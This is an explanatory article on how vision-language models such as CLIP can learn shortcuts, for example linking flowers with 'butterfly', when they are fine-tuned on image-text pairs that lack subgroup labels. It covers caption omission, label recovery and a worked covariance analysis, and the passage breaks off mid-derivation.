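# Shortcuts that vision-language models learn from image-text fine-tuning data without class or subgroup labels

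## What are vision-language models, fine-tuning and shortcuts?

A vision-language model is a neural network trained on images and text together. Some score how well a text fits an image, and others write text about an image. Developers often adapt a model to a particular domain by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller collection of images and their accompanying text from that domain, such as X-rays with radiologists' reports or product photos with catalogue descriptions. During fine-tuning, the model can learn a shortcut, which means it comes to rely on something that usually accompanies the right answer but does not make it right, such as the water behind a seabird. Shortcuts are hard to find in such a collection because the images have no labels for the water and usually none for the bird.

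*MultiInpaintCOCO* (Manea, Libovický and Rösch, 2026) sorts the models now in use into two families. Dual encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP 2, score how well an image and a text match and are standard for image search. Decoder-only models, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen, generate text. The two families are closely related because Gemma and Qwen take their image-processing part from the SigLIP line of dual encoders.

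### How CLIP learns from pairs

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and its text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Contrastive training adjusts both networks until matching pictures and captions have similar vectors and mismatched ones do not.

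A batch of three pairs is enough to show the procedure. Suppose the batch holds photos of a dog, a bicycle and a teapot, each with its own caption. The encoders produce three image vectors and three text vectors, all rescaled to length 1. Multiplying an image vector by a text vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they stand at right angles. Three photos against three captions make nine similarities. These are invented numbers for a model partway through training:

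| | Dog caption | Bicycle caption | Teapot caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photo | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Bicycle photo | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Teapot photo | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. CLIP's training treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these captions came with this photo?) and each column as the reverse question (which photo came with this caption?). The CLIP loss is the average penalty over all the questions:

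$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{jk}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{kj}/\tau}}\right]$$

$N$ is the number of pairs in the batch, and $s_{jk}$ is the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$, so $s_{jj}$ is the similarity of a true pair. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how much a small difference in similarity counts, and CLIP learns it along with its other parameters. The logarithm is natural. The left-hand fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image $j$, and the right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the right image for caption $j$.

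With $\tau = 0.1$, the dog photo is matched to its own caption with probability $e^{3}/(e^{3}+e^{1}+e^{0}) = 0.84$, for a penalty of 0.17. The teapot photo fits the dog caption as well as its own, so its probability is only 0.47 and its penalty is 0.76. The average over the three rows and three columns is 0.36. A model with nine equal similarities would have a loss of $\log 3$, about 1.10. Each training step shifts the weights of both encoders slightly to lower the loss. In this batch, that mainly means moving the teapot photo towards its own caption and away from the dog's.

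Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so a single training step involved over a billion similarities. The only supervision is still which images and texts match, as the textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out. No term in the loss depends on which part of a photo produced the match.

SigLIP uses the same supervision with a different loss. The loss, described in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), treats each cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question about whether the image and text match, so it doesn't need to add up whole rows and columns.

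### Classifying without labelled examples

Once trained, CLIP can sort images into classes without any labelled examples of the task. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog.", and the text encoder turns each one into a vector. A new image goes to the class whose text vector is most similar to the image's own:

$$f(x)=\arg\max_{c}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x),\phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

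where $x$ is the image, $t_c$ the text for class $c$, $\phi_I$ and $\phi_T$ the two encoders, and sim the cosine similarity. This is zero-shot classification. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes of everyday object, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way, as good as an earlier standard network that had trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures. The wording of the texts matters. The template "A photo of a {label}." gained 1.3 points over the bare class name, and averaging over 80 templates gained another 3.5.

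The same method can check an X-ray for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material instead of air). The model compares the X-ray with the texts "consolidation" and "no consolidation", and the better-fitting text is the answer.

### Models that write text

LLaVA set the pattern for the text-generating family. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from three parts: CLIP's image encoder, a language model called Vicuna, and a small projection layer between them. The projection converts the encoder's output into vectors of the kind that the language model uses for words, so the image enters the language model as if it were a stretch of text. The model then writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its probability for a whole answer is the product

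$$p(\text{answer}\mid\text{image, question})=\prod_{i} p(x_i\mid\text{image, question},x_{<i})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer and $x_{<i}$ stands for everything before it. Training raises this probability for the answers in the data. There are no mismatched pairs to push apart.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first trained only the projection layer, using about 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the projection layer and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises, which GPT-4 had written from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the images. CLIP's image encoder stayed fixed throughout. Later developers have largely settled on the same design, in which a ready-made image encoder feeds a ready-made language model, according to *Empirical Recipes for Efficient and Compact Vision-Language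 Models* (2026).

### Why people fine-tune

General models do badly on images that are rare on the web. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images and detecting tumours in lymph-node tissue. Labelling such images by class takes experts and money. However, the images often come with text written for another purpose, and contrastive training can use that text unchanged.

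Chest X-rays are the clearest case. In *Expert-level detection of pathologies from unannotated chest X-ray images via self-supervised learning*, Tiu, Talius and colleagues (2022) trained CheXzero, a CLIP-type model, on 377,110 X-rays paired with radiology reports, without class labels. Its average AUC on five conditions was 0.889. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it; guessing gives 0.5.) On another summary measure, the difference between CheXzero and three radiologists was not statistically significant. For pathology, the review *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* describes PLIP, a CLIP model trained on 208,414 image-text pairs from medical Twitter and other public sources.

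In *Contrastive language and vision learning of general fashion concepts* (2022), Chia, Attanasio and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on over 700,000 product photos and descriptions from the luxury retailer Farfetch. Given a description of a Farfetch product that was not in the training data, the fine-tuned model ranked the right photo in its top five 66% of the time, compared with 28% for the original CLIP. The benefit was much smaller outside Farfetch's catalogue. On DEEP, a public set of less standardised clothing photos, the zero-shot classification score rose only from 0.45 to 0.47.

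Fine-tuning datasets can also be very large. Google's *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes further training of a SigLIP image encoder on more than 33 million medical image-text pairs, of which 32.6 million were small patches of pathology slides. The resulting model, MedSigLIP, works alone as a scoring model and is also the image encoder of MedGemma, which generates text. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) compares the two on four sets of skin images. MedSigLIP classified more accurately on every set, by about 10 percentage points on average. Test results for a scoring model are therefore poor evidence about a text-generating model, and vice versa, even when both start from the same image features.

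### Shortcuts and the Waterbirds dataset

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. Its toy example is a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners, so nothing in the data indicates that the network should use shape rather than position. The network learns to use position, so it scores well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to guessing when the shapes move.

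A shortcut is a model's learned reliance on a feature that correlates with the right answer in training but does not make it right. The core feature, here the shape, is the one that does make the answer right.

A dataset called Waterbirds has become a standard test for shortcuts. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, either open water or forest. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Every image carries two labels:

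- The class label is an entry from the fixed list of possible answers, in this case "waterbird" or "landbird". The bird is the core feature.
- The subgroup label records a further feature that splits each class into parts, in this case a water or a land background.

Together the labels divide the images into four groups. The smallest, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on this set and measured an average test accuracy of 97.3%. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, was 60.0%:

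$$\text{worst-group accuracy}=\min_{g}\ \frac{\text{number of correct answers in group } g}{\text{number of images in group } g}$$

The average hides the problem because it weights each group by its share of the training set. Waterbirds on land make up about 1.2% of that set, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still average almost 99%. Some of the measured error comes from incorrect labels. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) notes the known mislabeling of three landbird species as waterbirds, though this hardly explains a gap of 37 points.

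Group-robust training uses subgroup labels to compute the loss separately for each group, then adjusts the model to reduce the largest of these losses instead of the overall average. In experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, it raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6% when combined with a strong penalty on large weights.

Average accuracy is also a poor guide to worst-group accuracy in today's scoring models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public CLIP-type models, without fine-tuning, on UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures in which both the background and a second object hint at the type of car. Three models with ImageNet accuracies between 83% and 85% had worst-group accuracies of 31.2%, 73.6% and 86.4% on UrbanCars. Across all the models, worst-group accuracy correlated moderately with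 the amount of training data (0.41) and had almost no correlation with model size (0.05).

When a model scores low on one group, someone still has to judge whether its reliance on a feature is legitimate. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (Yang, Nushi and colleagues, 2023) contrasts a model that misses boats when there is no water behind them with one that misses taxis that are not yellow. Both models rely too heavily on one feature, but water is not part of a boat, whereas yellow paint arguably belongs to the idea of a taxi. Accuracy figures cannot settle this judgement, and Yang and colleagues leave it to a person who knows the domain. The judgement is separate from both the correlation in the data (boats usually appear with water) and the shortcut in the model (it relies on the water). The data can also contain the correlation without the model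 learning the shortcut.

### Butterflies and flowers

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, give an example of how this applies to image-text fine-tuning. A CLIP-type model is fine-tuned on captioned animal photographs. Butterflies sit on flowers, so most photographs with "butterfly" in the caption also show a flower, while the other animals mostly appear without one. The model may then link the look of a flower with the word "butterfly".

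The model correctly labels typical photographs, such as a butterfly on a flower or a lizard on a rock. The shortcut shows up in two other groups: butterflies without flowers, which the model tends to miss, and other animals with flowers, which it tends to call butterflies. Comparing groups within a class distinguishes a shortcut from general weakness on that class. A model that is bad at recognizing butterflies will miss them with or without flowers, while a model with the shortcut does much worse when there are no flowers.

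Anyone can pick out the equivalent groups in Waterbirds by sorting on two columns of labels. The butterfly collection has only photographs and free text, and the caption of a butterfly on a thistle may well not mention the thistle.

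## How do image-text pairs differ from labelled data?

The same butterfly photographs could come with class labels, with both class and subgroup labels, or with free text. The kind of annotation determines which checks are possible on the data and on a model trained with it. In the table, $x_i$ is the $i$-th photograph, $y_i$ is its class, $a_i$ records whether it contains a flower, and $t_i$ is its caption.

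| Dataset | One row | Class balance | Class-by-feature table | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with class, $(x_i, y_i)$ | Photo 17; butterfly | Yes | No | No |
| Image with class and subgroup, $(x_i, y_i, a_i)$ | Photo 17; butterfly; flower | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Image with free text, $(x_i, t_i)$ | Photo 17; "A painted lady warming up in the morning sun" | No | No | No |

Class balance is the number of photographs in each class, so checking it only takes a count of the $y_i$. A class-by-feature table also needs the $a_i$. Here is one for an invented collection of 1,000 photographs:

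| | Flower | No flower | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Other animal | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Flowers appear in 90% of the butterfly photographs and 10% of the others. Cramér's V puts this correlation on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). For a table with cells $a, b$ in the top row and $c, d$ in the bottom row, it is

$$V=\frac{|ad-bc|}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}$$

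which comes to 0.73 here. Varma and colleagues use the same measure when they build training sets with a correlation planted on purpose.

Suppose a model classifies every photograph correctly except the 20 butterflies without flowers. Its overall accuracy is 98%. Someone with class labels can also calculate that it recognizes 90% of butterflies, which looks like a mild weakness. Only someone with subgroup labels can see that its worst-group accuracy is zero.

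Captions alone are not enough to calculate any of these figures. We can still measure how often the model matches a new photograph to its caption, but a model that relies on flowers can do well on that test because most of the new photographs also show butterflies on flowers.

### Why text is not a set of labels

Annotators who assign class labels must choose from a fixed list for every image. Captions have an open vocabulary, so anyone counting what a collection contains must first decide what to look for. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, looked for 4,029 concepts taken from 27 test datasets. They searched the captions of large web collections for matching words and ran an image-tagging model over the images. They often found a concept in an image but not in its caption, or the reverse. Their method could not count anything outside the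 4,029 concepts.

People also use different words for the same thing. *Cap2Det* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives three captions for one scene. The first contains "person" and "bicycle", the second "man" and "bike", and the third only "bicyclist". A search for the class names finds only the first caption. Adding a list of synonyms finds the second, but still misses the bicycle in the third.

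Several different captions can be correct for one image. Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, use a photograph with the captions "a couple of boats and a red car" and "a couple of boats and car on a street". Only the first gives the car's colour, and only the second mentions the street. They write such data as one image with a set of $k$ captions, $(x, \{t_1,\dots,t_k\})$. The standard research collections COCO and Flickr30k have $k=5$. Fine-tuning data often has a single text per image, so it is partly chance whether the dataset includes the street or the colour.

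The most serious difference for an audit is that an object missing from a caption may still be in the image. In a subgroup column, "no flower" means that somebody looked and found none. If a caption doesn't mention a flower, there may have been no flower, or the writer may not have thought it worth mentioning. The second case, called caption omission, is common. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) used 500 photographs in which annotators had marked almost everything visible. The photographs contained 8.04 main objects on average, and captions mentioned an average of 2.7 of them.

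Leaving flowers out of captions distorts word counts mainly when writers do it more often for some animals than for others. Suppose they mention the flower in 10% of the photographs that show a butterfly on one, because butterflies usually sit on flowers, and in 60% of those that show another animal with a flower, because that is more surprising. The word "flower" then appears in the captions of 18 of the 200 butterflies (9%) and 48 of the 800 other animals (6%). The correlation between butterflies and flowers, measured by Cramér's V, falls from 0.73 in the images to 0.05 in the captions. Among photographs whose captions don't mention a flower, 89% of those showing butterflies still contain one, compared with 4% of those showing other animals.

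Those rates are invented, but some evidence supports the pattern. *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (2015) defines reporting bias as the gap between what exists in an image and what people mention. The paper describes a model that estimates the two separately, and notes that the model's predictions seem to fit psychological research in which people notice typical properties without mentioning them. A feature that nearly always accompanies a class is typical of it, so writers have less reason to mention the feature as the correlation gets stronger.

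### Named, sometimes named and never named

How much an auditor can learn from the text depends on the naming rate, the share of images with a feature whose text mentions it. Let $p_c$ be the share of images in class $c$ that contain the feature, and $r_c$ the naming rate in that class. If nobody mentions a feature that isn't there, a word search finds it in a share

$$q_c = r_c\,p_c$$

of the class. The auditor sees $q_c$ and wants to know $p_c$. Incidental features fall into three cases:

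- **Named.** The naming rate is close to 1 in every class, as it might be for colour in a product catalogue whose descriptions always state it. Word counts are then a fair substitute for a subgroup column, apart from synonyms and mistakes.
- **Sometimes named.** The naming rate is somewhere between 0 and 1 and may differ between classes, as with the flowers above. In one of their training sets, Varma and colleagues made people appear together with couches in photographs from COCO and kept the captions that came with them. A caption for such a photograph may mention the person, the couch, both or neither. Word counts can point to a correlation here, but a low count does not rule one out.
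- **Never named.** The naming rate is 0, so a search finds nothing however strong the correlation is. Varma and colleagues give the example of marks that a surgeon has drawn on the skin next to a mole. They imitated this case by adding a red rectangle to pictures of digits and clothes, with captions that never mention it.

If the word "flower" is rare in the text, the images may contain few flowers, or the text may seldom mention the flowers they contain. Someone has to look at the images to find out which.

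### Why people leave things out

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, explain omission using pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context. They start from the principles of conversation set out by the philosopher Paul Grice: say as much as the listener needs and no more, say only what you have evidence for, be relevant and be clear. From these they predicted that captions would rarely contain four kinds of information:

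- **Spatial relations.** "A cat and a dog" is enough for most purposes. "A cat left of a dog" gives the cat's position an importance that it probably doesn't have, and leaves open whose left is meant.
- **Counts.** Few readers care whether there are six cats or "a group of cats", and the writer would have to count them.
- **Negation.** Nobody looking at a picture of a cat and a dog has a reason to write that there are no parrots.
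- **Time.** If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to add that the ball will come down afterwards.

A writer would include such details if somebody had asked about them. People who write captions usually don't know who will read them or why, so they write what seems worth saying in general.

Kamath and colleagues tested the prediction on the text of four datasets. LAION-2B pairs web images with their alt-text, the description that a web page attaches to an image. Paid annotators wrote COCO's captions. The other two datasets, the training data of the text-generating models LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo, include questions and answers as well as captions. The researchers first searched for keywords: "left of", "right of", "under" and "on top of" for space, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for time.

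Many of the matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25". The researchers therefore took 100 matches for each kind of information in each body of text, and checked by hand whether the words really expressed it and whether it was visible in the image. Multiplying the keyword rate by the share of genuine matches gave an estimate of the true rate. Each cell below has the keyword rate followed by that estimate, as percentages:

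| | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | Molmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 0.3 → 0.1 | 3.7 → 3.7 | 5.8 → 4.7 | 3.3 → 2.2 |
| Counting | 8.8 → 1.7 | 10.8 → 10.4 | 12.4 → 6.0 | 28.8 → 16.8 |
| Negation | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 5.2 → 1.4 | 6.0 → 3.2 |
| Time | 0.9 → 0.2 | 0.2 → 0.1 | 1.7 → 0.6 | 2.9 → 0.3 |

For comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The estimates are rough. Only about a fifth of the number words in LAION were genuine counts, and with 100 checked examples, the 1.7% estimate could plausibly be from 1.0% to 2.4%. The keyword lists are also short, so they miss captions that express the same thing in other words. Even allowing for both problems, negation and time are uncommon in LAION and COCO.

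Captions written by a model have similar gaps. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text under instructions to include counts and positions, but fewer than half of the number words were actual counts. Many of the errors were false descriptions, such as "left of" for something on the right. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) gives the example of "a cat sitting on a table near a lamp", which is accurate but leaves out a spiral-bound notebook, the cat's markings and the lamp's material, all details that a fluent model can easily omit.

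Kamath and colleagues then tested whether instructions change what people write. They took 100 COCO photographs and had online workers caption them under four sets of instructions: those used for COCO, for LLaVA-1.5 and for PixMo (Molmo's caption collection), and a new set asking for all four kinds of information. The table gives the number of captions out of 100 that really contained each kind:

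| | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions ask for counts and positions, and workers included more of both. They hardly ever wrote about time until the instructions asked for it. When workers had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, the share of captions with spatial relations and counts roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions used negation or mentioned time.

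The study concerns counting, space, time and negation. It did not measure how often captions omit backgrounds, medical devices or other incidental objects, and it did not test any model for shortcuts, so applying it to shortcuts is an inference. The inference has some support, because a flower under a butterfly is as obvious as a ball coming down, and nobody asks caption writers to mention either. However, objects and colours are easier to put into words than time or negation, and a model can learn them from other images. Kamath and colleagues set aside cases like "yellow banana", which people write less often than "green banana", because a model can learn what yellow looks like from other yellow things. It could likewise learn what a flower looks like from garden photographs. It may not be able to learn what a surgeon's skin marking looks like in this way if no text in the collection ever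 mentions one.

If the inference holds, it also limits what better captions can do. Workers wrote about the things the instructions named. A team that already suspects flowers can ask workers to mention them, but it can't ask about a feature it hasn't thought of.

### Captions made from class labels

Many experiments on vision-language models use captions built from a labelled dataset instead of free text. The experimenter puts each class name into a fixed sentence to make captions such as "The image shows a nine". Varma and colleagues did this for 100 of their 620 fine-tuning datasets, using small pictures of clothes and handwritten digits. The other 520 used COCO photographs with their original captions.

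A template caption is equivalent to a class label, because deleting the fixed words gives back $y_i$ exactly, with no synonyms to resolve and no omitted classes. The CLIP loss treats only one caption per image as correct, but two photographs of butterflies can have the same template caption. The loss then penalizes the model for matching the first photograph to the second one's caption, even though the caption is correct for both. *Finetune like you pretrain* (2022), which fine-tunes CLIP on text made from class labels, calls these cases class collisions.

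*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) avoids them by dividing the target among all the captions of the same class:

$$Q_{ij}=\begin{cases}1/n_i & \text{if } y_j=y_i\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$Q_{ij}$ is the share of image $i$'s target that goes to caption $j$, and $n_i$ is the number of pairs in the batch with the same class as image $i$, including its own. In a batch of two butterflies and a lizard, the target for the first butterfly is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,0)$ instead of $(1,0,0)$. The formula works only because the class labels $y$ are still available. With free text, somebody would first have to decide that "A painted lady warming up in the morning sun" and "Butterfly on a thistle" belong to the same class.

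Real captions also teach a model things that class names do not. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *Caption supervision enables robust learners*, trained a CLIP-type model on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, paired with text from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its accuracy was 57.4%, but fell to 47.6% when they kept the same pictures and blanked out every word except the class names and the words of the test prompt.

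In *TextTeacher*, Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect when they trained ordinary ImageNet classifiers on labelled images with text as an additional training signal. Accuracy was 77.5% without text, 77.4% with the class names as text, and 78.3% with machine-written captions. The class names did not help because the classifier already had the labels.

Results on template captions therefore carry over only partly to free text. Templates always name the class in the same words and never mention anything incidental, so they are reasonably representative of captions that leave out the surgeon's skin markings, at least in what they omit. They are less representative of a collection where some captions mention the flower, because the model then also learns from the word "flower". The effect of that word depends on how the training loss uses it.

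### Recovering labels from the text

An auditor who has only free text can try to derive labels from it, usually by listing words for each class and searching every caption for them. An image gets a class label if its caption contains a word for that class alone, and stays unlabelled or is dropped from the dataset if its caption matches no class. Captions that match several classes need a further rule. Feuer and colleagues compared strict matching, which gives such an image no label, with rules that keep one or all of the matching classes.

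They checked the method on the 100 ImageNet classes, where human labels exist. The result depended on which parts of the Flickr text they searched, here with the rule that keeps one class:

| Text searched | Share of assigned labels that were right | Share of all images with a right label |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 94% | 49% |
| Tags | 87% | 58% |
| Titles, tags and descriptions | 89% | 72% |

Searching more text than just the titles correctly labelled more images, but a larger share of the assigned labels were wrong. On a comparable selection from OpenImages, another collection of labelled photographs, even the best version correctly labelled less than 10% of the images. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) suggests that ImageNet is easier because its creators selected images largely by their accompanying text, whereas the labels and captions in OpenImages are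 independent. The OpenImages figure is probably the better warning for someone with a collection of ordinary reports or posts.

Sometimes the caption doesn't contain enough detail to identify the class. Nauen and colleagues used a simple classifier to predict a picture's ImageNet class from its machine-written caption alone. It was right 52% to 53% of the time, even though it was trained on human labels.

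Captions also name things that aren't in the picture. *VEIL* (Rai and Kovashka, 2023) took object names from captions as labels and used two object-recognition models to check whether the objects were there. The recognizers confirmed 95% of the labels for COCO, 74% for Conceptual Captions (filtered alt-text from the web), 60% for RedCaps (posts from Reddit) and 46% for SBUCaps (descriptions by Flickr users). Some captions used the word as part of another term, as in "car park", or figuratively, as in "elephant in the room". Others described something that had happened earlier or was outside the frame. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the recognizers missed some objects. When Rai and Kovashka looked at 100 rejected labels from each of the three web collections, the object was at least partly visible in over 40% of them.

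These errors matter for shortcuts because many of them are not random. Among the rejected SBUCaps labels whose object was missing from the image, 42.5% of the images showed something that usually appears with that object, such as water without a boat. The two annotators agreed only moderately on this question, so the exact figure is uncertain. An image of empty water labelled "boat" strengthens the correlation an auditor is looking for. Feuer and colleagues also found that the kind of error matters. Labels from word matching and from a CLIP model were almost equally accurate (89% and 90%), but classifiers trained on equal amounts of each reached 71.4% and 77.8%.

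More sophisticated parsing can fill in objects that the caption omits, but it can also add objects that the labels do not list. Ye and colleagues trained a text classifier on COCO captions and labels to predict which objects were probably in a picture. It found about 62% of the labelled objects with 92% precision, compared with about 61% and 81% for a hand-made synonym list. For a photograph of a man making pizzas, the classifier correctly added a bottle, a bowl, a cup, a knife and a spoon that no caption had mentioned. It also added a chair and a refrigerator, which COCO's labels do not list for that picture.

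The classifier makes such guesses from what usually appears together. If it had learned that butterflies come with flowers, it could add "flower" to all 200 butterfly photographs in the invented collection. The table would then no longer show which 20 photographs lack flowers, and those are the ones that would expose the shortcut. Varma and colleagues search the captions only for class names and look for the incidental feature in the images themselves.

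## How does training on pairs produce a shortcut?

In contrastive training, a model can use any image feature that helps it pick out the right caption. If most photographs captioned "butterfly" contain flowers and few others do, a flower is evidence for a "butterfly" caption, even if no caption mentions flowers. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) worked this out exactly for a simplified version of CLIP in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. In their model, the similarity between an image and a text is a sum of products of an image feature and a text feature, each weighted by the covariance of the two features across the training pairs.

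### From the loss to the covariance

Describe an image by a list of features $u_1, u_2, \dots$, such as how strongly it shows a butterfly or a flower, and a text by a list $v_1, v_2, \dots$, such as whether it contains the word "butterfly". Xue and colleagues use linear encoders, which can only multiply features by fixed numbers and add up the results. The similarity is then

$$s(u,v)=\sum_i\sum_j g_{ij}\,u_i v_j$$

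where $g_{ij}$ is the weight that training gives to image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ together.

They also replace CLIP's loss with a simpler one: the average similarity of mismatched pairs, minus the average similarity of matching pairs, plus a penalty on large weights. Leaving out random noise, this comes to

$$L=-\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,g_{ij}+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_{i,j}g_{ij}^2$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is the average of $u_i v_j$ over matching pairs minus its average over mismatched pairs. This difference is the covariance of the two features, which is positive if they tend to be high together and zero if they are unrelated. The number $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty.

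Each weight can be solved for separately. The derivative of $L$ with respect to $g_{ij}$ is $-C_{ij}+\rho\,g_{ij}$, which is zero when $g_{ij}=C_{ij}/\rho$. Since $\rho$ scales every similarity equally, it has no effect on which text fits best and can be set to 1. The trained model's similarity is therefore approximately

$$s(u,v)\approx\sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,u_i v_j$$

This formula does not require image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ to describe the same thing. The look of a flower gains weight towards the word "butterfly" because the two occur together, and would even if the word "flower" did not exist. *SAGE* (2025) defines bias in CLIP-type models around this situation, using the example caption "a photo of a landbird", which leaves out the land behind the bird.

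### A butterfly without flowers

Suppose a fine-tuning set has 1,000 photographs and half of the captions say "butterfly". Flowers appear in 90% of the butterfly photographs and 10% of the rest. If we code the presence of the butterfly, the flower and the word as +1 and their absence as −1, each averages zero, so the covariance of any two is their average product.

Features also differ in strength, which is the size of the signal they produce in the image encoder. Bright petals may be easier to detect than a small insect with folded wings, so we give the flower strength 1 and the butterfly strength 0.5. The butterfly's image feature is then +0.5 or −0.5.

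The butterfly feature always agrees with the word, so its covariance with "butterfly" is 0.5. The flower feature agrees with the word in 900 photographs and disagrees in 100, for a covariance of (900 − 100)/1,000 = 0.8. The score of an image for the text "butterfly" is

$$s=0.5\,u_{\text{butterfly}}+0.8\,u_{\text{flower}}$$

The text "no butterfly" gets the same score with the opposite sign, so the model answers "butterfly" whenever $s$ is above zero.

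| Photograph | Number in training | Score for "butterfly" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butterfly with flowers | 450 | 0.25 + 0.80 = 1.05 | Right |
| Butterfly without flowers | 50 | 0.25 − 0.80 = −0.55 | Wrong |
| Other animal with flowers | 50 | −0.25 + 0.80 = 0.55 | Wrong |
| Other animal without flowers | 450 | −0.25 − 0.80 = −1.05 | Right |

The model classifies 90% of the training photographs correctly but has a worst-group accuracy of zero. It gives the butterfly some weight, but the flower contributes more to the score. A feature's strength affects its contribution twice, once through the covariance and once through the image being scored. If the butterfly were as strong as the flower, it would contribute 1 against the flower's 0.8, and the model would classify every photograph correctly even with the same correlation in the training data.

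Adding the word "flower" to some of the captions would not help this model. The new word would get its own weights, but they would add the same amount to the scores for "butterfly" and "no butterfly", because neither caption mentions flowers. The covariance between the look of a flower and the word "butterfly" would still be 0.8.

Full-size CLIP models show a pattern like this. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, counted how often pairs of words shared a caption in LAION-400M, a web collection of 400 million pairs. They compared the count with what chance would give:

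$$\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)=\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is high when two words appear together more often than their separate frequencies would suggest. Qu and Xie generated 200,000 images, each showing an object from ImageNet next to something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could identify the ImageNet object. The model's accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (correlation of 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%.

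An image generator might draw unusual combinations badly, which would also lower accuracy. Qu and Xie therefore tested real photographs by pasting small pictures of other objects into ImageNet images. The correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. Rare words cannot explain the result because PMI already adjusts for how common each word is. But PMI depends on word counts, so it covers only objects that captions name.

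### How contrastive training could resist shortcuts

Xue and colleagues mainly wanted to explain the opposite observation, that CLIP often performs better than ordinary classifiers when backgrounds and styles change. They compared contrastive training with supervised learning, which trains a classifier on images with class labels, and found two ways contrastive training can favour the core feature.

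Cows vary a lot in shape and colour, while the grass behind them looks much the same from photo to photo. A supervised classifier only has to separate cows from other classes, and it can do this reliably using the grass. A contrastive model also has to distinguish photos within a class. For example, it has to match "a brown cow lying down" to the right photo and not to one of a black-and-white cow standing up. Grass doesn't help distinguish these photos because it appears in both.

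In the mathematical version, there are two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and two features. The core feature is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background feature is close to $a$, which is also +1 or −1 and equals $y$ in a share $p$ of the training images. In the test images, $a$ has nothing to do with $y$, so half of them are conflicting cases, where the background points to the wrong class. For now, the captions describe everything in the image, including what the individual cow looks like. The covariance formula gives

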